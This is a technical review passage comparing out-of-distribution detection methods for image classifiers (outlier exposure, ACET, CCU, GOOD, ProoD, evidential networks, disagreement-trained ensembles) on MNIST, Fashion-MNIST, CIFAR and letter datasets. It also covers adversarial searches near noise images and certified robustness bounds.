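Outlier exposure may have little room left for improvement on letters. If every I and O were indistinguishable from a 1 and a 0, a detector would rate them less familiar than a random digit only about half the time. With 26 equally common letters, an otherwise perfect detector would then score about 96%. This limit is rough, since a dotted i does not look like a 1 and some other letters also resemble digits.

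On clothing, the ensemble scored 99.2%, and the three methods that train on photographs scored 99.9% or 100%. On noise with evenly distributed pixel values, the ensemble scored 97.9% and those three methods scored 100%. The ensemble also ranked below those methods in the Feng experiment, but here it was already close to perfect.

The ensemble classified digits slightly more accurately than the other methods. Its error rate was 0.4%, compared with 0.5% for the baseline, 0.6% for ACET and CCU, and 0.7% for outlier exposure. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, these rates amount to about 40 errors for the ensemble and 70 for outlier exposure.

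### Unequal information

Meinke and Hein describe their comparison as fair because they tuned every method on the same set of photographs and then tested it on other kinds of image. That is fairer than tuning each method separately for every test set, which some earlier papers did. But the methods still had different training data. Outlier exposure, ACET and CCU trained on 128 photographs alongside every 128 digits in a training step, while the ensemble trained only on digits and their altered copies.

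The ensemble also had an advantage, since it used five networks and each of the other methods used one. The table doesn't include an ensemble of networks trained with outlier exposure, so it doesn't show whether the benefits of the two methods add up, as they did in the 2019 Feng experiment on clothing.

Meinke and Hein also trained a version of ACET that starts from random noise instead of photographs. With digits as the familiar images, it scored 93.5% on letters, compared with 95.0% for the version with photographs and 92.1% for the ensemble. About half of ACET's lead over the ensemble disappears without the photographs. However, the two versions also alter their images by different amounts, so the photographs may not account for the whole difference.

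The method with generated outliers scored 92.8% on letters, also without training on photographs. Without real outliers, a single network with a training penalty scored about one point higher than an ensemble of five. CCU trained on photographs but scored 92.0%, so training on them does not guarantee better detection of letters.

Of the methods in this comparison, the noise version of ACET is the most similar to the uniform acceptance penalty. It is stronger because it searches around each noise image for a version that makes the network confident, whereas the uniform penalty uses its random points unchanged. This difference may help explain why a single penalised network in the 2019 Feng experiment was much worse than an ensemble at rejecting the unseen digit 9. The 9s are also a harder test than most letters, and Meinke and Hein's networks had already learned that digit.

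### Clothing as the familiar class

ACET and outlier exposure lost their advantage over the ensemble when the networks learned clothing and the digits were unfamiliar. The ensemble and the baseline both scored 96.7%, ACET 96.4% and outlier exposure 96.3%, so neither averaging nor training on photographs helped.

These differences are too small to rank the methods. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test, run five times with ensembles of five networks. The ensembles were trained on Fashion-MNIST and scored images by how much their networks disagreed. Their AUROC on MNIST digits averaged 89.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. Meinke and Hein do not report variation between runs, but if their results vary nearly as much, a gap of 0.4 points could easily be chance. The ensembles of Sale and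 colleagues did better against KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, averaging 96.9%.

The two papers' ensembles also differ by about seven points on the same pair of datasets. One likely reason is that Meinke and Hein scored inputs by the confidence of the averaged prediction instead of by disagreement among the networks. Differences in architecture and training may also contribute. With digits as the familiar images and clothing as the unfamiliar ones, Meinke and Hein's ensemble scored about 14 points higher than the best of Kirsch's. Scores from different experiments are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

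Training on photographs still helped when the unfamiliar images were also photographs. Outlier exposure and CCU both separated clothing from grayscale CIFAR-10 pictures perfectly, while the ensemble scored 86.1%, about five points below a single ordinary network. But this test strongly favours methods that train on photographs. The CIFAR pictures are part of 80 Million Tiny Images, and Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove them from their outliers to keep training and test images separate.

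The two versions of ACET fit this explanation. Training with photographs instead of noise raised its score against grayscale photographs from 91.6% to 96.2%, but barely changed its score against digits, which went from 96.5% to 96.4%. Training with photographs apparently helps a clothing classifier reject other photographs, but hardly helps it reject thin pen strokes on a black background.

With clothing as the familiar class, outlier exposure scored an anomalous 99.3% against handwritten letters, three points more than against handwritten digits. It is unclear why training on photographs would help a network reject letters more than digits, and variation between runs may explain part of the gap.

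### Letters as training outliers

Dhamija and colleagues used handwritten letters, which are much closer to digits than photographs are, as the outliers for a digit classifier. Their Entropic Open-Set loss has the same form as outlier exposure. For a letter, the loss is lowest when the network gives every digit the same probability.

A second version, the Objectosphere loss, also acts on the network's features, the vector of numbers from which its last layer calculates the class scores. Training pushes the features of letters towards zero and penalizes the network when a digit's feature vector is shorter than a set length. If all the features are zero and the last layer adds no constants, every class score is zero, so the class probabilities are equal.

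They compared both with an ordinary network and with a network that had an eleventh output for "background" and learned to assign letters to it. For each network, they set the threshold so that it accepted 1% of the unfamiliar images, then measured the percentage of digits that it both accepted and read correctly:

| Training | Devanagari characters | Printed letters (NotMNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
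|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no letters | 7.8 | 49.5 | 92.9 |
| Background class, with letters | 75.3 | 90.7 | 97.3 |
| Entropic Open-Set, with letters | 95.8 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| Objectosphere, with letters | 96.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 |

The last three rows are a fair comparison because all three networks learned from the same letters. The network with the extra class did worst, especially on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. Dhamija and colleagues point out that a background class forces all outliers into one region of the feature space, whatever they look like. Training for equal probabilities lets an unfamiliar character share features with a familiar digit, as long as the network's response is weak.

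The strict threshold makes the differences look especially large. If the networks are allowed to accept 10% of the Devanagari characters instead of 1%, the ordinary network classifies 90.1% of the digits correctly and the Entropic Open-Set network 97.9%.

Dhamija and colleagues also compared their penalised networks with a deep ensemble on NotMNIST, and the plots show the penalised networks performing clearly better. But this test was even less equal than Meinke and Hein's. NotMNIST contains the letters A to J in printed form, and the penalised networks had trained on handwritten letters, so only the style was new to them. The ensemble had not been trained on any letters, and its members were plain networks without convolutions.

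For the unfamiliar images used in training, resembling the digits mattered more than resembling the test images. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters also helped it reject photographs, but training it with photographs did not help it reject letters. They attribute this to the importance of hard examples. A network can learn to reject photographs from crude differences, such as a bright background, that don't help it tell an 8 from a B.

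This seems to contradict Meinke and Hein, whose digit classifier improved from 89.2% to 95.8% on letters after training on photographs. The difference may be due to Meinke and Hein using a much more varied collection of images than the CIFAR images Dhamija and colleagues used. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers are more useful when they are more varied. The networks also differed, because Dhamija and colleagues reduced each image to two features so that they could plot them.

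If closeness to the digits helps, training with the uniform acceptance penalty's random points should do little to improve rejection of inputs near the digits, because those points lie even further from the digits than photographs do. This is consistent with the revised Feng experiment, where a small improvement on 9s probably remains after allowing for the penalised model's stricter standard.

### Evidential networks

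An evidential network changes the training loss without using any outliers. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with an output that gives each class an amount of evidence, which can be zero but not negative. With *e* as the evidence for a class and *K* classes,

probability of the class = (*e* + 1) / (total evidence + *K*)

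uncertainty = *K* / (total evidence + *K*)

With ten classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of 10% and the uncertainty is 1. If the network assigns 40 units of evidence to the 8 and none to any other class, the probability of an 8 is 41/50, or 82%, and the uncertainty is 0.2. The loss penalises prediction errors, variance in the predicted probabilities and evidence for wrong classes. The weight on the last penalty starts at zero and reaches its full value after ten passes through the data.

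Unlike outlier exposure or the uniform acceptance penalty, this loss applies only to the training digits, so it does not directly control how much evidence the network finds in other images.

Even so, the evidential network was far less confident on NotMNIST than a deep ensemble, dropout sampling and several Bayesian networks. Sensoy and colleagues found that it gave many more letters an entropy close to the maximum. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, the same as the ensemble's.

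In Meinke and Hein's table, however, the evidential network scores three points below the ensemble on handwritten letters and level with an ordinary network. The two results are compatible because the NotMNIST plot covers only letters, while AUROC compares letters with digits. The plot therefore does not show whether some digits also received high entropy, and if both letters and digits become less certain, AUROC may not improve. High entropy is easy to produce because of how the network converts evidence into probabilities. With ten classes, it needs roughly 180 units of evidence for one class, and none for the others, before the entropy falls below 0.3, the threshold Feng and colleagues used.

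The two tests also used different letters, printed in one and handwritten in the other, and Meinke and Hein trained their own version of the method. On clothing, their evidential network scored 99.3%, almost the same as the ensemble.

### Whether a B should look like an 8

Maximum entropy may be the wrong output for some letters, although Sensoy and colleagues expect it on letters and Dhamija and colleagues train for it. A capital B looks much more like an 8 than a 2, so someone who had to read it as a digit would choose 8. An output of 10% for each of the ten digits does not reflect that resemblance.

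Whether this is a mistake depends on what the probabilities mean. If they are conditional on the image showing a digit, as softmax probabilities are, most of the probability for a B should go to the 8. If they also have to reflect uncertainty about whether the image is a digit, they need to be more even, so a single set of ten numbers can't fully serve both purposes.

A network can abstain without giving every digit equal probability, though. Suppose it gives the B a 70% probability of being an 8 and 20% of being a 3, and splits the rest evenly among the other digits. The entropy is about 1.0, well above the threshold of 0.3, so the network abstains while still ranking 8 first. The uniform acceptance penalty allows this, whereas outlier exposure and the Entropic Open-Set loss keep pushing the network towards equal probabilities on their outliers.

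When letters are used as outliers, the push toward uniform predictions can also affect real digits. Suppose a round shape appears in training equally often as a zero and as the letter O, and both carry the same weight in the loss. The loss is lowest when the network gives zero a probability of 55% and each other digit 5%. The entropy is then about 1.7, so a threshold of 0.3 would reject every real zero of that shape.

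In the experiments of Dhamija and colleagues, the average entropy on familiar digits rose from 0.015 for the ordinary network to 0.050 with letters added to the training data and the Entropic Open-Set loss. The average on unfamiliar images rose much more, from 0.32 to 1.98. The small increase on familiar digits probably came mostly from the zeros and ones that look like letters.

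## Noise images altered to raise a network's confidence

A network that rejects every random noise image in a test may still accept images very close to them. Both the test and the estimate of the uniform acceptance penalty during training cover only sampled points, which can all miss a region of accepted images that lies a short distance from nearly every one of them.

For example, suppose a model receives noise images of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1. It adds the values of some fixed set of pixels, subtracts the rest, and accepts the image if the total is at least 48.5 above the average for random noise. The total has a standard deviation of about 8.1, so the cutoff is six standard deviations above average and the model accepts roughly one noise image in a billion. But raising every added pixel by 0.1 and lowering every subtracted pixel by 0.1 increases the total by about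 74. More than 99.9% of noise images are therefore within 0.1 per pixel of an image the model accepts, and a test on 10,000 random images would almost certainly not reveal this.

### Searching near a noise image

Hein and colleagues, who proved the theorem about confidence far from the training data, searched for noise images that a network classifies with high confidence. Their search starts from a noise image and can change each pixel by up to 0.3. At each step, it calculates how small changes to the pixels would affect the network's top probability, then shifts the pixels in the direction that raises that probability, staying within the limit. After 200 steps, it keeps the image that produced the highest confidence. The altered images still look like noise to a person.

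Finding an image that receives high confidence proves that the network fails near that starting point, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such image exists.

### CEDA and ACET

The same paper proposes two training methods. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

average over training images of [ −ln *p*(correct class) ] + λ · average over noise images of [ ln *p*(top class) ]

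The second term is lowest when all classes get equal probability. With λ set to 1, half the images in each training step are noise. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the rest have random pixel values. Hein and colleagues blur all the noise images, then restore the contrast, which leaves soft light and dark patches.

The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), runs a 40-step search around each noise image during training, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. It then applies the same loss to the image found that gives the network's highest confidence.

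CEDA is the closer relative of the uniform acceptance penalty, because both average a charge over random points without searching around them.

Sampling more random points would not make the acceptance penalty as effective as ACET. The model in the example accepts only a billionth of the space, so even an exactly calculated penalty would be only a billionth of the maximum. ACET would penalize the model for nearly every noise image, because nearly every one has an accepted image nearby. Feng and colleagues tested their networks on noise but did not search near it for accepted images, so the results for CEDA are the best available indication of how well a penalty on sampled points withstands such a search.

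### Results on digits and photographs

Here are the FPR@95 values, in percent, for networks trained on MNIST digits:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 12.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| EMNIST letters | 37.4 | 35.8 | 31.3 |
| Grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered noise | 100 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Both methods almost eliminated the errors on clothing but helped much less with letters. This fits the Feng experiment, where a penalty on random points reduced acceptance of clothing far more than acceptance of the unseen digit 9. CEDA and ACET each had an error rate of 0.7% on digits, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 0.5%.

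The ordinary network rejected all the unaltered noise and none of the altered noise. CEDA did slightly better than ACET on altered noise, although it had never trained on any. That did not carry over to the other training sets, as the AUROC on altered noise shows:

| Training images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.1% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.4% | 6.2% | 100.0% |
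| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.0% | 1.5% | 99.8% |

CEDA scored 100% on unaltered noise with all four training sets. For the three sets of colour images, that score was no evidence of how CEDA would perform on images close to the noise.

Even ACET's protection around noise did not extend to images similar to the training data. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of 85.6% after ordinary training, 85.0% with CEDA and 85.2% with ACET. When the other images were house numbers, which differ more from CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 85.0%, 97.8% and 98.1%.

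When Hein and colleagues repeated their test of scaling up random noise on networks trained with ACET, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence on MNIST rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵. After the scaled images were moved back into the permitted pixel range, the MNIST network had more than 95% confidence on none of them, but the house-number network still did on about half. The theorem still applies to an ACET network, but on MNIST the high confidence occurs far outside the range of real images.

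### Building densities into the prediction

CCU (certified certain uncertainty), the method of Meinke and Hein, changes the model so that low confidence far from the data is a mathematical certainty. Let *s* be the softmax probability of a class, *K* the number of classes, *p*(*x*) the estimated density of familiar images and *q*(*x*) that of unfamiliar ones. The model's final probability for the class is

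( *s* · *p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)/*K* ) / ( *p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*) )

Suppose the softmax gives one digit a probability of 99%. If the familiar density is a hundred times the unfamiliar density, the final probability is 98%. If the two are equal, it is 54.5%. If the familiar density is a hundredth of the unfamiliar density, it is 10.9%, close to the 10% each of ten classes would get in an equal split. The mixing never changes the order of the classes, so it does not itself affect accuracy.

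Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell curves with different centres and widths. Training fits both mixtures together with the classifier, using photographs as the unfamiliar images. Meinke and Hein chose Gaussian mixtures because it is easy to control the values these densities take far from the data. More powerful density models can assign high densities to images unlike any in their training data.

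The theorem requires every bell curve for unfamiliar images to be wider than every bell curve for familiar ones. Narrower curves fall off faster, so the ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) shrinks towards zero far from the data, whatever the softmax outputs. For any small ε, the theorem gives a distance from the nearest training image beyond which no class can get a confidence above (1 + ε)/*K*. That distance is larger if ε is smaller, if the centres of the two mixtures are further apart, or if the curves have nearly equal widths. Training enforces the condition by keeping every unfamiliar curve at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one.

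A second result gives an upper limit on confidence for every image in a ball around a given point. It combines the highest value that *p*(*x*) could take in the ball with the lowest that *q*(*x*) could take. Both results use a distance that gives more weight to changes in directions where familiar images vary little.

### The worst case for an ensemble

Meinke and Hein then tested ten methods inside such balls. They drew 200 noise images and found the largest ball around each in which CCU provably gives no class a confidence above 1.1 times an equal share, or 11% for ten classes. They searched each ball for the image that got the highest confidence, using 500 steps and 50 restarts. The search succeeded if that image got a higher confidence than the median familiar image or, for methods that don't use confidence, a more familiar-looking score.

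| Method | Digits: search succeeded | Digits: AUROC | CIFAR-10: search succeeded | CIFAR-10: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one ordinary network | 100% | 1.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Dropout sampling | 99% | 8.6% | 90.5% | 23.9% |
| Evidential network | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 100% | 7.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Generated outliers | 43.5% | 54.4% | 100% | 25.3% |
| ODIN | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
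| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 35.2% | 100% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 0% | 100.0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| CCU | 0% | 100.0% | 0% | 100.0% |

The same digit ensemble had scored 97.9% on unaltered noise. An ensemble rejects random noise because its members are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer by chance. A search, however, adjusts the image until the averaged prediction is confident, which requires the members to agree. Ensembles trained on the other three training sets also failed for every ball.

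This test favours CCU because the balls are defined as regions where it cannot fail. The balls are also large, and some of the altered images differ a lot from the original noise. But Meinke and Hein checked that no ball contained a training or test image, so it is still reasonable to require low confidence throughout each ball.

ACET's protection on these images also depended on the shape of the region searched during training. The version in this test trained on photographs. Meinke and Hein's noise-trained version searched only within 0.3 per pixel during training. It withstood every search on digits, but the search succeeded in 64.5% of the balls on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% on house numbers. They attribute these failures to the small overlap between the balls and the regions searched in training.

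CCU's guarantee holds only far from the familiar data. An image of a shoe or a letter may be too close to the digits for the bell curves to separate them.

### Guarantees around clothing and letters

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) extended guarantees to images of this kind. Its method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each unit in the network could take if every pixel varied within set limits. If a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer limits the gaps between class scores, and therefore the network's confidence.

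The limit is always valid but can be much too high. If *a* and *b* both depend on the same pixel, they may never reach their extremes together, and the calculation does not account for this. GOOD therefore trains the network to keep the calculated limit low around a large collection of photographs.

The next table gives AUROC for digit networks when each pixel of the unfamiliar image may change by up to 0.3. A search can miss the worst image, and the calculated limit can be too pessimistic, so the true worst case lies between the last two figures in each group.

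| Training | Clothing, unaltered | Clothing, after search | Clothing, guaranteed | Letters, unaltered | Letters, after search | Letters, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 34.2% | 0% | 88.0% | 31.4% | 0% |
| CEDA | 99.9% | 82.1% | 0% | 92.6% | 52.8% | 0% |
| ACET | 100.0% | 98.4% | 0% | 95.9% | 61.5% | 0% |
| CCU | 100.0% | 76.6% | 0% | 92.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GOOD | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

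Every method except ordinary training used photographs here, even CEDA and ACET, which originally used noise. GOOD's guarantee is substantial for clothing, although its training included no clothing dataset, but almost worthless for letters. However, a change of 0.3 per pixel is large, and some letters need little change to become a plausible digit, so no good network could score near 100%.

CCU did worse than the ordinary network on altered letters, and it had no useful guarantee under these rules even for noise. Its bound applies to balls that follow the shape of the digit data, and a ball large enough to contain every change of 0.3 per pixel is too large for the bound to be informative.

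GOOD's 99.0% on unaltered letters seems too high if every O counts as a zero. The network gives low confidence to most Os, including some that people would read as zeros. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that it uses different features than people do. It may partly be detecting differences in how the two datasets were prepared. If so, the score overstates how well it would reject letters from other sources.

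The searches were difficult because a network's output can be completely flat around unfamiliar images, where small changes to the pixels give the search no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues also started searches from images that had fooled other networks, and without these starting points CEDA looked much more robust than it was. This raises some doubt about CEDA's 99.8% on altered noise in the earlier digit test, although CEDA still scored 100% around uniform noise in the stronger test.

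### Separating the guarantee from the classifier

GOOD made detection of unaltered images worse on CIFAR-10. When training applied the limit to every photograph, AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for ordinary training. The network architectures that suit interval bounds also classify less accurately than the best architectures.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) avoids much of this drawback by using two networks. A small network estimates the probability that an image is familiar, and training keeps its interval bounds low around unfamiliar photographs. An ordinary classifier of any design predicts the class. The method, ProoD, combines the two outputs in the same way as CCU, with the small network in place of the Gaussian mixtures. If the small network provably gives every image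 in a region at most a 20% chance of being familiar, and there are ten classes, then no class can receive a probability above 0.9 × 20% + 10%, or 28%, in that region.

ProoD classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as an ordinary network. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 98.3% on unaltered images, and was guaranteed to be at least 53.3% for any change of up to 0.01 per pixel. This guarantee is modest, but a search for harmful changes cut the ordinary network's AUROC to 0.3%. For larger photographs of animals, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was between 57% and 67% against flowers, cars and aircraft.

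The paper also weakens the case for relying on ACET. A stronger set of searches reduced a retrained ACET network to 4.6% on altered house numbers. Meinke and colleagues found that ACET training gave inconsistent results and sometimes almost no protection.

None of the tested methods, including ProoD, could guarantee a useful limit on FPR@95. A positive guaranteed AUROC means that some familiar images will always rank above altered unfamiliar ones. But with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the model could still accept nearly all the altered ones despite this guarantee.

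### Later certificates and defences

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) gave a certificate for existing networks of any design, without retraining. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, then cleans each copy with a diffusion model trained to remove noise. It runs the network on the cleaned copies and combines the outputs, so the result can change only gradually as the image changes. The certificate covers changes up to a limit on their total size, measured as straight-line distance, rather than a limit on the change to each pixel.

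*HALO* (2025) trains a network to classify images, detect unfamiliar ones and resist alterations at the same time. It reports that current methods, including its own, face significant challenges on larger and more complex datasets.

Ordinary confidence scores are as vulnerable as they were in 2019. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) altered unfamiliar images by about 0.03 per pixel to raise the network's confidence. For CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC of the largest predicted probability fell to 3.8%. Their defence, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of each image and combines the median score with a bonus for scores that vary little. ROSS raised the AUROC to 52.7%, but FPR@95 was still 90%. It has no certificate of robustness, and adding more noise improves its resistance but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

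Two other certificates from 2026 protect against different failures. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that provably rejects any familiar image an attacker has altered to get a wrong answer, provided the alteration is within a set size. The proof uses a known limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar images, such as shoes.

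*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning during use, with a guaranteed limit on how often they wrongly flag familiar inputs. In one test, an attacker moved unfamiliar inputs three-quarters of the way towards familiar ones, as measured by the network's features. The limit held, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector caught fell from 62% to 0.4%.

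## Ensembles trained to disagree on unfamiliar inputs

The searches around noise images defeated ordinary ensembles by finding images on which all the members agreed. Members can also agree on an unaltered image of a shoe. If five networks each assign a probability of practically 100% to the digit 1, the entropy of their average prediction is practically 0, so the ensemble accepts the shoe.

Now suppose an extra term in the training loss rewards the members for giving different answers to inputs unlike the training digits, and two of the five switch to a 7. The 3 to 2 split has an entropy of 0.67, so the ensemble rejects the shoe. The penalised ensemble of Feng and colleagues uses a term that penalises each member for accepting, instead of one that rewards disagreement.

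### Why separately trained members agree

The members of a small ensemble may agree by chance on an input far from any training data, which makes the ensemble look certain. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls this uncertainty collapse. Chance can't be the whole explanation. Adding members should eliminate chance agreement, but in the paper's one-variable example, even an ordinary ensemble of 120 networks was overconfident in a region without data.

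The members also share an architecture, a training set and a loss, so different starting weights may not make them differ much. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, trained small networks from different random starts on two-dimensional data, and the resulting classifiers were "strikingly similar". *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports the same problem in networks that process linked data. Disagreement between members rarely exceeded a tenth of its possible maximum, and they kept agreeing on shifted data, where their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, concludes that users have to check whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

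### Rewarding disagreement across the input space

Jain and colleagues train all the members together to minimise

average loss on training data − γ · average variance of the members' predictions at random inputs

The first term trains every member to predict the familiar data well. The second term lowers the total when the members' predictions differ elsewhere. (This γ is unrelated to the weight on information borrowing in the Feng experiment.) Each training step draws one random input per training example, uniformly from the whole bounded input space, as the uniform acceptance penalty does.

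The method, called MOD, predicts numbers instead of classes. If it were applied to the probability of a 1 in the shoe example, the variance among the members' predictions would rise from 0 to 0.24, the maximum for five members.

A theorem in the paper supports sampling uniformly. With *N* possible inputs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of any source of unfamiliar inputs from the uniform distribution is at most ln *N*. Any other sampling distribution gives some input a probability below 1/*N*, and a source that produced only that input would diverge from that distribution by more than ln *N*. Uniform sampling is therefore the safest choice against the worst possible source. However, shoes are not the worst possible source, and the theorem doesn't establish how far disagreement at random points carries over to them.

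Jain and colleagues recommend the largest γ that does not worsen the loss on held-out familiar data. This seems a better rule than the cross-validation Feng and colleagues used to choose λ, because cross-validation does not favor a penalty that neither improves nor worsens performance on held-out data.

They compared ensembles of four networks with and without the extra term. The figures are losses on unfamiliar inputs. They can be negative, and lower is better:

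| Prediction task | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary ensemble | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly a protein binds to a DNA sequence | The 10% of sequences that bind most strongly | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| The same | Sequences with more than 80% of the bases G or C | −0.694 | −0.701 |
| A man's age from a photograph | The oldest 10% | 1.310 | 1.129 |

The DNA figures are averages over 38 proteins. MOD did better on 26 of them in the first row of the table, but on only 20 in the second. It also did better on six of nine standard datasets where the unfamiliar examples were those with the highest outcomes. The loss on familiar data also fell slightly in all three tests in the table.

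Uniform sampling suits DNA because there are only about 32,000 sequences of eight bases and every random draw is a real sequence. With photographs, random draws are only static. There, an older method that reduces correlation between the members only on the training data reached 1.173 and achieved about three-quarters of MOD's improvement. Much of the gain on faces may therefore not depend on sampling the whole space.

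One variant of MOD moves each random input a step towards lower disagreement before applying the reward, much as ACET searches around noise images for high confidence. This variant had the best average rank on the nine standard datasets, but the extra step can double the training time. All these experiments measure how good the predictions are on unfamiliar inputs, so they give only indirect evidence about rejecting such inputs, for example an image of a shoe.

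### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

Țifrea and colleagues use real images instead of random points. They assume that someone has collected a batch of unlabelled images, some familiar and some not, without knowing which are which. For a digit classifier, the procedure would be:

1. Train a network on the labelled digits and make a copy for each ensemble member.
2. Choose a different digit for each member, and give every image in the batch that digit as its label. One member's batch then consists entirely of "1s" and another's entirely of "7s".
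3. Continue training each member on the labelled digits together with its falsely labelled batch.
4. Stop when accuracy on held-out digits is highest.

Stopping training early keeps the members in agreement on familiar images. A network takes a long time to learn a false label of 7 for a real 3, because the training set has thousands of correctly labelled 3s, but it quickly learns the same label for a shoe, because the set has no correctly labelled shoes. If training stops in between, the members still agree on the 3 but each gives the shoe its own false label. Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a stopping time exists for a simple two-layer network, provided the data form well-separated clusters with few false labels in each.

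An image's score is the average distance between the predictions of each pair of members. In the 3 to 2 split over the shoe, six of the ten pairs disagree completely, so the score is 0.6. If all five members gave different answers, the score would be 1.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of score. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the pairwise score gave an AUROC of 100%, while the entropy of the average prediction gave 36%. This is probably because CIFAR-100 has so many classes. Five confident members with five different answers produce an entropy of only ln 5, or 1.61, but members that are unsure among a hundred classes can produce up to 4.61 on a familiar photograph.

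Țifrea and colleagues also tested ensembles of five small networks on images of digits and clothing. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the share of familiar images that the model accepts when the threshold rejects 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Higher is better for both.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Ordinary ensemble | Trained to disagree | Single classifier, same batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
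| Digits | Clothing | 81% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Clothing | Digits | 87% / 42% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 94% / 72% | 99% / 96% | 99% / 94% |
| Five clothing classes | Five similar classes | 64% / 7% | 94% / 67% | 95% / 66% |

The ordinary ensemble had to reject 99% of the digits to reject 95% of the clothing. Training for disagreement removed this problem. It helped even with unseen digits and similar garments, which are inputs close to the training data, where random points and photographs are least useful.

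The last column gives the results for a single network trained, again with early stopping, to tell the labelled images from the unlabelled batch. It did about as well as the ensemble, so on these images the improvement came from having the batch, not from disagreement. Disagreement mattered more for harder images. When half the classes of CIFAR-100 were familiar and half were not, the single network scored 66%, an ordinary ensemble 78% and the ensemble trained to disagree 81%.

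In the digit and clothing tests, half of each batch was unfamiliar, and the networks were tested on the same images they had trained on without labels. Reusing these images seems to have made little difference, since the result for similar garments was identical on fresh images. Needing a batch is a more serious limitation, because the batch must contain at least a few examples of whatever is new, and the method can't judge images as they arrive. The networks also take longer to learn false labels for unfamiliar images that resemble correctly labelled ones, so training may stop before the members disagree on all of them.

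### Altered images and points near the edge of the data

Some recent methods use neither random points nor unlabelled batches. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) rewards disagreement at chosen points near the edge of the training data, so that the disagreement spreads outwards.

In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) attach five small output layers, or heads, to each of three fixed networks that classify satellite images. They train the heads to label sharp training images correctly and to differ from one another on blurred ones. They chose blur after testing nine alterations on an ordinary ensemble. Heavy blur raised that ensemble's average entropy from 0.08 to 0.75, while rotation raised it only to 0.10.

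On one set of unfamiliar aerial images, this ensemble had an AUROC of 97.1% and an FPR@95 of 15%, compared with 94.8% and 24% for an ordinary ensemble of five complete networks. Its accuracy on familiar images was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary ensemble. The same heads trained without the reward had an AUROC of 95.1%, so the reward produced most of the lead. With a second architecture, the lead in AUROC shrank to 0.3 points. On images whose classes overlapped with the familiar ones, that version had a worse FPR@95 than the ordinary ensemble, 39% compared with 31%, when both scored images by disagreement.

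### Different weights, same function

Heads that share a network are especially prone to agree because they all receive the same features, and making their weights differ may not prevent this. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) attached 32 heads to a network trained on the digits 0 to 4. Pushing the weights of the heads' first layers apart left the heads' outputs as similar as before, since the next layer could undo the difference. Penalising correlation between the heads' intermediate outputs did separate them, and AUROC on the digits 5 to 9 rose from 88.8% to 94.4% with no loss of accuracy.

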